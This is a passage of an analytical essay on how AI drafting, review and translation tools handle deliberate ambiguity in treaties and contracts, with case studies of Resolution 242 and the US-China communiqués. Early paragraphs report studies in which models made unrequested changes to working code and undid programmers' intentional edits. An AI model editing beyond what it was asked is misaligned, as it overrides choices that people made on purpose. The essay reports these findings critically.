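Tests of newer models mostly involve computer code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models faulty programs for which the researchers knew the smallest repair. Many strong models fixed the fault but also added checks or reorganised code that already worked. One version of GPT-5.5 solved about 82 per cent of the tasks, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. The Claude model made small edits and still had a high success rate, so over-editing does not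 seem to be unavoidable in capable models.

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) studied what models do after a programmer has changed AI-written code. On average, leading models altered 3.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 1.5 for models given extra training on real programmers' edits. In 71 per cent of their errors, the leading models undid the programmer's change. If models do the same when editing legal text, this could be a serious problem for negotiators, who often depart from standard wording on purpose. A tool might restore the standard phrase because it is common in such clauses. Code is an imperfect guide, however, because a programmer can run tests to check that an edited program still works, and there is no such test for whether an edited treaty still allows the same readings.

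*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) examines grammar correction of English prose where the author's phrasing should be left alone. It suggests that models overcorrect partly because prompts state a goal, such as "Keep the meaning the same", without saying which edits are allowed. That goal depends on the model recognising that a moved modifier or a new definition changes the meaning. An instruction to leave modifiers and defined terms alone avoids the need for that judgment.

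Research on missing contract terms shows where a model's knowledge of what is normal helps and where it fails. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the hidden term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time. Language models were right 88 per cent of the time when given only the rest of the contract.

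The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but their accuracy fell to about 60 per cent when the parties had chosen something unusual. Even then they did better than any of the human groups. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' accuracy came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract. When the researchers reversed terms elsewhere in a contract, the predictions changed accordingly, which shows that the models used the contract's language as well as market practice.

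This is good evidence that a model can help when somebody has forgotten a term. But every question in the experiment had an answer, because the parties had agreed on one before the researchers hid it. Arbel and Hoffman limit their argument to cases where the parties "did not deliberately disagree". Israel and Jordan may well have deliberately disagreed about who would pay for the additional water, which their treaty doesn't specify. A model could still suggest a sensible division of the cost, and its 88 per cent success elsewhere might persuade an official that this was what the governments meant.

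### Drafting treaties and answering questions about them

In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to draft a treaty that would keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council could sign. ChatGPT's draft banned AI from automating a decision to launch, but allowed it to give "advisory, predictive, or analytical support" to the people deciding. Deeks and Hollis considered this a very credible first draft. ChatGPT wrote it in about fifteen seconds, and they would have needed several days.

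A few days later, Deeks and Hollis gave ChatGPT its own draft back. Unprompted, it suggested several changes to make the treaty more robust and more appealing to the five governments, including a clearer definition of "direct human control". Deeks and Hollis thought the clearer definition was a good idea. It probably would make the treaty easier to verify, which matters a great deal in arms control, but it is doubtful that it would make the treaty more appealing. According to their article, China was unwilling in 2023 to promise to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents did affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quoted statement does not define human control, and a detailed definition might have been harder for them to accept.

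ChatGPT did show some political awareness in a second exercise, drafting an extradition treaty between the United States and China. Its draft included a right to refuse requests meant to punish someone for their race, religion or political opinions, which is somewhat unusual in American practice. When Deeks and Hollis asked why, it cited concerns about political persecution in China. A model may therefore have relevant background on a negotiation and still recommend a definition without considering whether the other side could sign it. Deeks and Hollis based this on a few conversations with a system whose information ended in July 2024, and they were not testing open wording.

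The same problem can arise when an official asks a model what existing treaties require. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga (2026), in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, consider three agreements on marine biodiversity: the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Nagoya Protocol and the newer BBNJ Agreement on the high seas. In their example, researchers collect genetic material from a country's waters and from the high seas next to them, using the traditional knowledge of an Indigenous community. A company later develops a product from the published data. The question is who must share the benefits with the community.

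The Nagoya Protocol requires benefit-sharing for traditional knowledge, but it does not cover the high seas. The BBNJ Agreement covers them but does not resolve how it relates to the Nagoya rules on traditional knowledge. A lawyer would explain that the answer depends on how one reads the two agreements together. Nanda and colleagues argue that a conventional model would give one confident answer as though the law were settled, and that more training data would not fix this because the treaties leave the question open.

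Their data come from a narrower task and do not test that prediction. Four models had to find the relevant rules for 15 legal questions in a database of 377 treaty provisions. For the best model, 77 per cent of the provisions it selected were relevant, but it found only 53 per cent of the relevant provisions. It often missed duties that depended on several conditions or were spread across the treaties. Such omissions could also produce false certainty. An answer will look settled if the model finds the Nagoya duty to share benefits but misses the provision that limits where that duty applies.

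Nanda and colleagues want systems to choose among three responses: a definite answer when the provisions agree, a list of competing obligations when they conflict, and a warning when relevant provisions may be missing. They cite a 2025 evaluation as evidence that models do not do this reliably on their own. The 20 leading models it tested struggled to avoid answering unanswerable or badly framed questions. The comparison is reasonable, although a legal question with two defensible answers is not quite the same as one with none.

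### Contract-review tools that look for ambiguity

Companies sell contract tools partly on their ability to remove open wording. Spellbook says platforms like its own flag ambiguity, inconsistent terminology and missing provisions, and propose clearer wording and standardised definitions. This would be useful for many contracts, but the advertised changes overlap with several of the edits to the factory contract, and the description does not mention wording that the parties might want to keep open.

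Researchers often build the same assumption into their tests. Narayanan and Singh grade each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly likely to cause litigation). They use nine criteria, including freedom from "avoidable ambiguity", and a clause's final grade is its worst score on any of them. The most common grade was 3, "ambiguous or risk-prone", which they gave to 36 per cent of the clauses. Their examples of problematic language in confidentiality clauses include "reasonable efforts" and "appropriate safeguards".

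The word "avoidable" could in principle exempt a vague term that the parties need, but a grader who sees only the clause has little basis for identifying such terms. "Reasonable" appeared in more than half of the contracts that Scott and Triantis searched, so a tool that treated it as a defect would flag many ordinary contracts. The low grades may still have been fair for these clauses, since some also lacked procedures that a confidentiality agreement needs. But it would be risky to train or choose a review tool by such grades and then use it on a negotiated contract.

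Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested whether models could find flaws in contracts. They used AI to alter more than 7,500 real contracts, inserting problems such as contradictions, omissions and ambiguity, which they defined to include vague language. They then asked models whether each contract contained any discrepancies. In one set of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92 per cent of those with added ambiguity, but only about 49 per cent of all the contracts it flagged had been altered, which implies that it flagged most of the originals too. None of the four models was right much more than half the time on this task.

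Some of those apparent false alarms may have been reasonable, because real contracts contain open wording and mistakes. The test counts an original contract as clean and an added ambiguity as a flaw, so the same words, such as "within a reasonable time", could be acceptable in one document and wrong in another, depending on whether they were in the original or added for the test. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well raise fewer false alarms, but better reading alone would not reveal what the parties intended.

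Researchers sometimes criticise a model for leaving vague wording as it was. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns that when a privacy policy promises "reasonable measures" or "best efforts", a model's answer may keep the vagueness and further obscure the meaning. Consumers do need to know what a company will do with their data. But if the policy promises only reasonable measures, an answer that says the company encrypts everything would be clearer but might be false. The model could instead give consumers useful information by explaining that the policy does not specify the measures.

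## Keeping ambiguity in translation

A translation can remove a clause's ambiguity even when every word is correct, because languages differ in what a writer must specify. English lets a writer leave out "the" before a plural noun, while French usually needs an article or something in its place, and Russian has no articles. This difference bears on how much land Israel should give up under a 1967 UN Security Council resolution.

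### The missing article in Resolution 242

In the June 1967 war, Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242* (1967), which set out principles for a peace settlement. It calls for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It also affirms the right of every state in the area to live within "secure and recognized boundaries", and its preamble emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war".

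The English withdrawal clause has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories", so readers can take it to cover everything Israel captured that June or to leave the extent of the withdrawal to negotiation. The official French text has "des territoires occupés". After "retrait" (withdrawal), "des" is a contraction of "de" and "les", so the phrase means "from the occupied territories", which most readers would take to mean all of them.

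The French translator had no obvious alternative. "De territoires occupés", without the article, is possible, but it tends to suggest only some territories. Shabtai Rosenne, an Israeli diplomat and lawyer, considered "certains", but that means "some", which is not in the English either. Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official at the time, later wrote that the American and British governments raised the problem with France and the UN secretariat, who answered that there was no other solution in French.

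### How the Council arrived at the wording

The negotiations were mainly about the missing words. In July 1967 the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on a text that would have returned Israel to its pre-war lines. Arab diplomats rejected it because it acknowledged Israel's right to exist without addressing the Palestinian refugees. By November five drafts were circulating, and *Conceived in Law* (Lynk, 2007) compares them.

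| Draft | Extent of the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| India, Mali and Nigeria | "all the territories occupied" |
| Latin American states | "all the" occupied territories |
| United States | "occupied territories" |
| United Kingdom | "territories occupied in the recent conflict" |
| Soviet Union | back to the pre-war positions |

Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, had seen the American draft in advance and insisted that neither "the" nor "all" appear before "territories". For the British draft, Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, took the withdrawal clause from the American draft and the principle against acquiring territory by war from the drafts that demanded full withdrawal. He stressed the indefinite wording when speaking to the Americans and Israelis, and the preamble when speaking to the Arab, Soviet and non-aligned delegations. According to Israel's ambassador to the UN, Caradon also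 tried to add "the", but the Americans and Israelis refused.

The negotiators removed another ambiguity from the same clause. King Hussein of Jordan pointed out to President Lyndon Johnson that a call for withdrawal from "occupied territories" might be taken to mean that Jordan should leave the West Bank, because Israel's prime minister had also called that occupied territory. The Americans agreed to name Israel in the clause. An editor would therefore have helped by adding "Israel" but might have lost the agreement by adding "the" a few words later.

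The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1967) show that the delegates openly disagreed about the resolution's meaning on the day they voted. India said the resolution committed the Council to withdrawal from "all the territories", which it listed, but accepted that the parties might agree on mutual adjustments. Caradon replied that each delegation spoke only for itself and that only the resolution would bind them. Goldberg held back an amendment on limiting the arms race, which the Soviet Union also favoured, because any change might have upset the balance.

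After the vote, Eban told the Indian delegate not to read "adjectives and place-names" into the text. Eban said the delegations had deliberately left them out to avoid prejudicing anyone's negotiating position. The Soviet delegate insisted that the text meant all the territories. France said the French version, "equally authentic with the English", left no room for ambiguity. Argentina had voted in favour but would have preferred "a clearer text" with the words "all the territories".

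### What each side has argued since

Supporters of the Israeli position rely mainly on this history, arguing that because the sponsors kept out "all" and "the" when delegations proposed them, nobody should now put them back. An article on the Embassy of Israel's website adds that the dispute over the withdrawal clause reached President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Ruth Lapidoth, an Israeli international lawyer, argues that the provision on secure and recognised boundaries would have no purpose if Israel had to return to the old lines. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Understanding UN Security* (2012) also notes that the Council acted under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which concerns the peaceful settlement of disputes, rather than Chapter VII, which covers action against threats to peace.

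The most thorough reply is *Resolution 242*, by the solicitor John McHugo (2002). McHugo imagines a park notice saying that dogs must be on the lead near ponds. No dog owner could claim that it applied only to some dogs or some ponds. The resolution itself calls for free navigation "through international waterways in the area", also without "the" or "all", and nobody thinks this protects only some waterways. By McHugo's count, ten of the fifteen Council members stated or implied that Israel had to withdraw from all the territories.

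The park notice shows that a missing article does not have to mean "some", but not that the clause means "all". Dog owners have no reason to think that anyone fought to keep "the" off the notice, whereas every delegate knew about the missing words in the resolution. Several of the ten statements also support McHugo less than the total suggests. He infers the British position from Caradon's praise for other speakers, and Argentina's wish for a clearer text implies that the existing text was unclear.

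McHugo asks whether the Council could seriously have intended an unclear text, and it probably could have. George Brown, the British foreign secretary in 1967, later wrote that the resolution could not have passed with either "the" or "all" in it. McHugo warns that later statements may be self-serving, and Brown's may be too, but it fits the sequence of drafts and what Eban told the Council that day.

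There has always been a middle position. Caradon said the 1967 line was a bad border that he had not wanted to make permanent. He expected small changes that benefited both sides, and wrote in 1981 that conquest could not justify annexing land. American officials in 1967 also expected only minor changes. On this view, the missing article left room for adjustments, and the preamble's principle against conquest limited their size. This still leaves open how much change is minor.

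Lynk argues that the ambiguity has allowed Israel to claim compliance while it continued to occupy and settle the land it valued most. By 2007 Israel had returned only Sinai in full. But a clear text would not have led to the land's return either if it had never passed.

The legal argument now focuses less on the article. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and should end as rapidly as possible. Sjahputra (2025), in *O Simultaneity, Thou Shan’t Flee to Unholy Divinity!*, argues that the Court's rulings reject a "simultaneous obligations" interpretation of the resolution, under which Israel's withdrawal is tied to the other side's obligations. Adding "the" or "all" to the resolution would not have settled when and on what conditions Israel must leave.

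### When several texts are authentic

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention covers treaties whose parties have adopted the text in more than one language. It has four main rules:

- Each authentic text has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails.
- A version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty provides for this or the parties agree to it.
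- An interpreter presumes that the terms have the same meaning in every authentic text.
- If the texts still differ after the interpreter has applied the ordinary rules in Articles 31 and 32, and no text prevails, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

The International Court of Justice used the last rule in LaGrand (2001). Germany had asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the case was pending. The Court issued an order, but Arizona executed him anyway. Whether the order was binding depended on the Court's Statute. The English text refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French has "doivent être prises", or "must be taken". The Court held that such orders are binding because its power to decide disputes would mean little if states could destroy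 the rights at issue before it ruled. This result matched the firmer French wording, but the Court based it on the Statute's purpose and did not simply choose the clearer text.

Resolution 242 is not a treaty, so Article 33 applies to it only by analogy. Lynk similarly argues that the English and French texts have equal status and need a single meaning. Full withdrawal fits both texts, since the English allows it and the French requires it. British and American officials answered that the resolution was a British text, negotiated in English, and that the English version should prevail.

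Under Article 33, an interpreter may turn to the preparatory work before reconciling the texts, and here that work includes the dispute over "the" and "all". If it shows that the Council meant to leave the extent of withdrawal open, the article in the French text looks like a side effect of translation. If it does not, Lynk's argument is strong, and the French text has removed an ambiguity from the English.

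Drafters can avoid this contest by naming a text that prevails. Egypt and Israel did so in their 1979 peace treaty, which is authentic in Arabic, English and Hebrew but gives priority to the English if interpretations diverge. A translator into Arabic or Hebrew is then less likely to change the legal obligation by accident. Under Article 33, an AI tool's translation has no authority of its own unless the parties adopt it as an authentic text, which gives it equal authority. They should therefore check it for lost readings before adopting it.

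A translator working from two authentic texts that differ may also have to decide which to follow. The UN's German translation of Security Council *Resolution 242* (1967) has "aus (den)* Gebieten", which means "from the territories" with the bracketed word and "from territories" without it. A footnote gives the English and French wording. The brackets are awkward, but they show a German reader where the official texts differ. A tool that removed them would have to choose which text to follow.

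### "Acknowledges" in English and Chinese

The English and Chinese texts of the communiqués on which US-China relations rest differ in a similar way. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" a view that it attributes to all Chinese people, both in Taiwan and on the mainland, that only one China exists and that it includes Taiwan. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, it "acknowledges the Chinese position" to the same effect, but the Chinese text uses a different verb from the one used in 1972.

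| Passage | English verb | Chinese verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, on Taiwan | acknowledges | rènshi dào (认识到), "is aware" or "realises" |
| 1979, on Taiwan | acknowledges | chéngrèn (承认), "recognises" or "admits" |
| 1979, on the government in Beijing | recognizes | chéngrèn (承认) |

The English text of the 1979 US–China communiqué uses two different verbs. The United States "recognises" the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, and it "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan. One can acknowledge a position without sharing it. The Chinese text uses the same verb, chéngrèn, in both places, so a reader can reasonably conclude that the United States accepts both. The Chinese wording isn't quite conclusive, since chéngrèn can also mean to admit that something is the case, and its object is still "the Chinese position".

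Senator Jacob Javits raised the discrepancy in 1979, when Congress was considering a law on future relations with Taiwan. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, answered that the United States regarded the English text as binding. The communiqué itself contains no clause giving either text precedence. The two published versions do not show whether the change of verb was a deliberate concession, a Chinese drafting success or something the Americans noticed too late. Whatever the reason, each government has a text it can quote at home.

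An AI tool could upset this arrangement by translating well. If an official gave it only the Chinese text of 1979 and asked for consistent terminology, it would sensibly translate chéngrèn as "recognises" in both places, and the United States would then appear to recognise China's position on Taiwan. Going from English to Chinese, a tool that used the 1972 verb would weaken the text Beijing relies on. A current model may well reproduce the official versions of such a famous document, but it could not do so for a new communiqué.

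### What the second language allows

Before judging a translation, one has to know whether the second language could have kept the original's readings.

A translation can sometimes keep an ambiguity easily. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) uses the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", in which the proposal may be Ravi's or Mohan's. The French "Ravi a dit à Mohan que sa proposition avait été rejetée" keeps both readings, because "sa" can refer to either man. A translator who instead names Mohan as the owner adds a fact that isn't in the English.

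In other cases the target language can preserve the ambiguity only with awkward wording. "An adviser briefed the committee" leaves the adviser's sex unstated. In Spanish the natural choices are "una asesora", a woman, and "un asesor", which can be generic but usually suggests a man when it refers to one particular person. "Una persona del equipo asesor" (a person from the advisory team) avoids the choice, but it is longer and adds a team that the English does not mention. Number can be ambiguous too. A Chinese clause may require a party's "代表" to sign, without indicating whether that is one representative or several. In English, "representative(s)" keeps both readings and is inelegant but familiar to lawyers.

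Sometimes the target language's grammar forces the translator to choose one reading. In the clause "The Bank shall notify the Borrower if its insurer objects", "its" could refer to either party. In German, the word for "its" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, and "die Bank" is feminine while "der Kreditnehmer" (the borrower) is masculine. The translator must therefore write either "ihr Versicherer", the Bank's insurer, or "sein Versicherer", the Borrower's. Writing "the insurer of the Bank or of the Borrower" would introduce a third meaning, because an objection from either insurer would then trigger the notice. The translator can explain both readings in a note but cannot keep both in the German sentence.

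Articles can force a choice in the same way. The Russian text of Resolution 242 has no article before "territories" because Russian has no articles. A translator who hadn't seen the official English version would have to write either "territories" or "the territories", and the second is probably more natural in English.

The French text of the resolution is harder to classify. If "de territoires occupés" is acceptable French that keeps both meanings, the translator could have preserved the ambiguity in a somewhat less natural style. If the phrase means only some territories, the translator had to choose one meaning. Fluent speakers disagree, so a tool would be too confident if it simply reported that no ambiguous translation was possible.

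Gain and colleagues draw a rule from such differences. A faithful translation should keep a real ambiguity when the target language has a natural way to do so, and should resolve it only if the source or its context supports one meaning. When the grammar forces a choice, several translations may be equally faithful, and nobody should treat one translator's choice as a fact about the original. This is a sound default for negotiated texts, though "natural" may be too strict a condition, because diplomats would often accept a clumsy phrase to keep a clause that took them weeks to agree on.

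### How quality scores can reward a settled reading

Developers usually evaluate machine translation with automatic scores, many of which compare the system's output with an existing human translation. If the human translation resolves an ambiguity, a system that keeps the ambiguity may score lower.

COMET, a standard metric, is supposed to guard against this by taking the source sentence into account as well. It is a neural network trained on human ratings, and it receives the source, the system's translation and the reference. Gain and colleagues tested how much the source really matters to the score. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and scored each one three times:

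1. with its own source and reference
2. with the source replaced by an unrelated sentence
3. with the reference replaced by an unrelated sentence

In the second case the translation no longer matches its source, so an evaluator who cared about faithfulness should give it a very low score. In the third the translation is still good, and only the reference it is compared with is wrong. COMET's average score fell from 0.882 to 0.840 when the source changed and to 0.446 when the reference changed, a drop more than ten times as large. Changing the reference had the larger effect in 99.5 per cent of cases.

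Two other metrics did better. XCOMET-XXL, a relative of COMET that also identifies errors, reacted about 1.5 times as strongly to the reference as to the source. Google's MetricX-24 averaged 1.3, relying more on the reference for translations into English and about equally on both for translations out of English. The excessive weight on the reference therefore depends partly on how a metric is designed, and developers can reduce it.

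This can penalise preserved ambiguity. Suppose the French reference for Gain's example is "la proposition de Mohan". One system writes "sa proposition", which keeps both readings. Another writes "la proposition de Mohan", which matches the reference but is less faithful to the English. A metric that depends mostly on the reference will tend to score the second higher. If developers choose or train models by that score, they may unintentionally favour systems that remove ambiguity.

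Gain and colleagues replaced whole sentences with unrelated ones, which shows what the metrics depend on but not how many points a translation would lose for preserving an ambiguity. The loss on one pronoun could be tiny, and if the reference translation also kept the ambiguity, the metrics would instead reward systems that did the same. The experiment still gives a good reason to distrust these scores for ambiguous wording.

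Using a language model as the judge does not automatically solve the problem. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 agreed with human rankings of translation systems 89.1 per cent of the time when given the translation and the reference, but 87.6 per cent when also given the source. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models are much better at comparing texts across languages. Still, a judge given a reference can take the easier route of comparing it with the translation, since both are in the same language. Gain and colleagues suggest that a judge should assess the translation against the source before being given any reference.

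### Gender-neutral translation as a test

The best-developed tests of whether a translation preserves ambiguity concern gender. English often leaves a person's gender unstated, while Italian, Spanish, German and Greek usually mark it on nouns, adjectives or articles. Researchers can therefore check whether a system adds a gender that the source did not state.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) introduces mGeNTE, a benchmark for translation from English into those four languages. Its sentences come from European Parliament proceedings, so they are closer to diplomatic language than those in most translation tests. The translation should indicate a person's gender in the set of sentences where the English does, and be neutral in the set where it does not. For example, "citizens" might become the Italian "la cittadinanza" (the citizenry) instead of the masculine "i cittadini".

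The two sets test for opposite mistakes. A system that always used gender-neutral wording would fail on sentences where the gender is known, just as a drafting tool that left everything vague would fail on clauses the parties had made precise.

The language models were consistently accurate when the English specified a gender. Their accuracy was lower and varied more on the neutral sentences, and was worst in Italian and Greek. Detailed prompts helped larger models most.

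The models also labelled each sentence as gendered or neutral, and the researchers compared the label with the translation. When a model chose the gendered label, its translation was almost always gendered. When it chose the neutral label, the translation often failed to match, and agreement was frequently below chance. The models were good at detecting when they should write neutrally, so most of their difficulty was in producing a neutral translation. A tool might likewise correctly report that a treaty clause has two readings and then translate only one of them. Asking it whether the source is ambiguous would not be enough to show whether its translation keeps both readings.

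These results date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Gender-neutral translation is also simpler than preserving a negotiated ambiguity. A neutral sentence must omit one kind of information, which the researchers can specify in advance, while an ambiguous clause must support two particular readings that may be specific to that document. A gender-neutral translation can also change something else. "La cittadinanza" is a collective noun, so in a treaty it might raise the question of whether a right belongs to each citizen or to the citizens as a body.

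### AI translation of diplomatic texts

The UN has supplied much of the material for research on translating official documents. Its translators produce the same texts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and a public collection aligns them sentence by sentence. In 2016 Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt, Tomasz Dwojak and Hieu Hoang used this collection to compare neural translation with the older statistical method in all 30 directions between the six languages. They found that the neural systems did as well or better in almost every direction, and they also measured how fast the systems ran.

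They measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words the output shares with the reference translation and does not use the source. A system that translated "from territories" as "des territoires" would score well if the UN's translator had done the same, and a system that used a more open phrase would lose points. The study was a reasonable test of general quality, but it could not show whether the systems kept an ambiguity.

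No published study seems to have measured whether AI translations of diplomatic texts keep deliberate ambiguity. UN documents would be a good place to start, because some of their ambiguities have a public negotiating record. Before treating the official translations as correct answers, researchers would have to establish which readings the original allows and whether each translation allows them too. For example, a French translation of Resolution 242 could match the official one word for word and still lose a reading that the English allows.

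## How a model can tell deliberate ambiguity from a drafting error

A drafting tool has to notice that a clause allows more than one reading, and then infer whether its drafters intended that. Inferring intent generally takes evidence from outside the clause, such as earlier drafts or meeting minutes. Researchers have often tested how well models notice ambiguity, but rarely whether models can infer intent.

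### Noticing that a text is open

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an early test, introduced a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. One contains "John and Anna are married", which may mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. The researchers asked models to rewrite ambiguous sentences, with a separate version for each reading. Human judges accepted 32 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites and about 90 per cent of those in the dataset.

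Even 32 per cent may have been too high. For the sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and the opposite to the other. The additions state whether he follows his dreams, but they don't explain the ambiguity, which is that following his dreams may be either his reason for ignoring the advice or the advice itself.

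Singhal, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Clarification Questions for Disambiguating Contracts*, built a system for contracts called ConRAP, which worked best with ChatGPT:

1. The model reads one sentence, lists its vague phrases and missing details, and writes a question about each.
2. The system searches the rest of the contract for answers.
3. If any question remains unanswered, the system marks the sentence as ambiguous.

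Human readers marked 524 of 1,000 sentences from commercial contracts as ambiguous. ConRAP caught 97 per cent of these, and the readers had marked 64 per cent of the sentences it flagged. The 97 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because these figures imply that ConRAP flagged nearly 800 of the 1,000 sentences. Singhal and colleagues prefer a combined score that penalises missed ambiguities more than false alarms. ConRAP scored 0.87 on this measure, but a tool that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.85.

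The readers were staff at an IT company who needed clear instructions to build from. They marked a promise to edit articles "as necessary to fit the overall tone of the site" as ambiguous, though a publisher might well want to keep that wording flexible. They found no sentences whose words or grammar had two distinct meanings, so the test covered only vagueness, missing details and unclear references. It cannot show whether ConRAP would detect a clause like the one about the 22 October positions.

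Newer models are good at finding some kinds of ambiguity when told to look. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models business tasks with three planted ambiguities each. All four spotted imprecise definitions almost perfectly, but their results varied widely on some other types. The models were given a list of possible types and told there were exactly three ambiguities to find, so the test could not show how they would handle an unambiguous text.

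False alarms remain a problem. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested whether models could tell whom or what a phrase referred to. With one prompt, OpenAI's o3 detected 73 per cent of the ambiguous cases and answered 42 per cent of the clear ones correctly. With another, it detected 84 per cent of the ambiguous cases but answered only 36 per cent of the clear ones correctly. A contract tool that made the same errors would raise doubts about many clauses that a lawyer would find clear.

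Models also tend not to mention ambiguity unless asked. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they did worse at recognising clear ones. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given background passages, so supplying more context may not make a tool more careful. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found a similar tendency in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Without a hint that a request was ambiguous, they usually tried to resolve it in their first reply and often assumed the wrong meaning.

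A drafting tool therefore needs a separate step for finding open wording, and how well that step works depends on what the tool asks the model. Dong and colleagues compared two ways of rating the ambiguity of 20 university speech policies. When a model rated ambiguity directly, its ratings correlated only weakly with how much people disagreed about applying the policies to real campus disputes. When a model played many different readers and applied each policy to the same disputes, the correlation was stronger but still moderate, at 0.48. For the factory contract, a tool might ask the model whether the Supplier must report scratched paint, and whether another competent reader could answer differently.

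Research on prediction markets, where people bet on events under written rules, also supports asking specific questions. In one market, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether models could predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

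Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, had GPT-4.1 grade each set of rules on ten specific flaws, such as failing to name a source for the result. They then trained a statistical model on those grades and on records of real disputes. Given a disputed and an undisputed market, the model picked the disputed one about three times in four. The two results are not directly comparable, and Hall and Paschal warn that GPT-4.1 may have known about some of the disputes and that events that are hard to call may be hard to write rules for. Still, detailed questions and feedback from real disputes seem more promising than asking a model for an overall verdict.

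None of this shows whether anyone wanted the openness. Whoever wrote "suit" probably just chose an everyday word.

### Signs in the document

*Privacy Washing* (2026) describes a system that finds contradictions in privacy policies, such as a company promising "we do not sell your personal information" and later stating that it discloses identifiers to advertising partners. The company may be relying on a narrow legal definition of "sell", may have updated an old template carelessly, or may be trying to mislead people, and the system cannot tell which. The paper calls this limitation inherent to automated detection and suggests that human experts with the policy's revision history could determine which explanation is right. Much of the experts' advantage would surely come from the revision history, which a model could also read.

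Some errors are visible in a single clause. "Within thirty (15) days" contains two different numbers, which hardly anyone would bargain for, and a reference to a section that does not exist is just as easy to recognise as a mistake. Deliberate ambiguity more often shows up as a slightly awkward phrase where a plain one was available, like "the question of the return" or "directly upstream from Deganya gates". But hurried drafting is awkward too, and some of the most carefully negotiated wording, such as "territories occupied in the recent conflict", looks normal to a reader who does not know the history.

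A model can compare the ambiguous clause with the rest of the document. If the drafters were precise about similar matters elsewhere, as they were in the water annex between Israel and Jordan and in Pfizer's agreement with Wyeth, they probably didn't leave this one open by accident. A clause that conflicts with the contract's definitions looks more like a mistake.

Differences in wording are misleading evidence when several people wrote the document, because they may reflect neither a compromise nor a drafting error. Congressional committees use words differently in different parts of one statute, and lawyers assemble contracts from old templates.

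A tool may also miss conflicts between distant sections. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted sixteen such conflicts in four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence. Neither section in a conflict was wrong by itself, and each AI agent saw only part of the document. The study also used copies without the conflicts to count how often models reported a problem that wasn't there. This test design matters for drafting tools because an agent that cannot see a document's definitions might mistake an error for a deliberate compromise.

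How surprising a loose term is depends on the genre. "Reasonable" is so common in contracts that its presence is very weak evidence of a mistake. It is also weak evidence of a deliberate choice, since a lawyer may have copied the clause without thinking. A tool can also apply the wrong genre's standards. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used Llama 3.3 to look for ambiguity in Greek statutes, and grouped together contradictory clauses and provisions that leave matters to later regulations. Contradictions are usually mistakes, but legislatures often leave matters to regulators on purpose.

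### Drafts, records and motives

Negotiators often put disputed words in square brackets, sometimes with the alternatives side by side, as in "the parties [shall] [should] report annually". If the final text replaces both alternatives with a phrase that could mean either, the drafters very probably intended the ambiguity. Competing drafts can also be evidence of intent, as they are for the missing "the" and "all" in Resolution 242.

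Brackets prove only that the parties disagreed at one stage. One side may have given way later, and the final phrase may have seemed clear to everyone. Bahrain thought the redrafting of its minutes with Qatar ruled out either country going to court alone, but most of the judges disagreed. A late change can also be a typing mistake, particularly if nobody commented on it.

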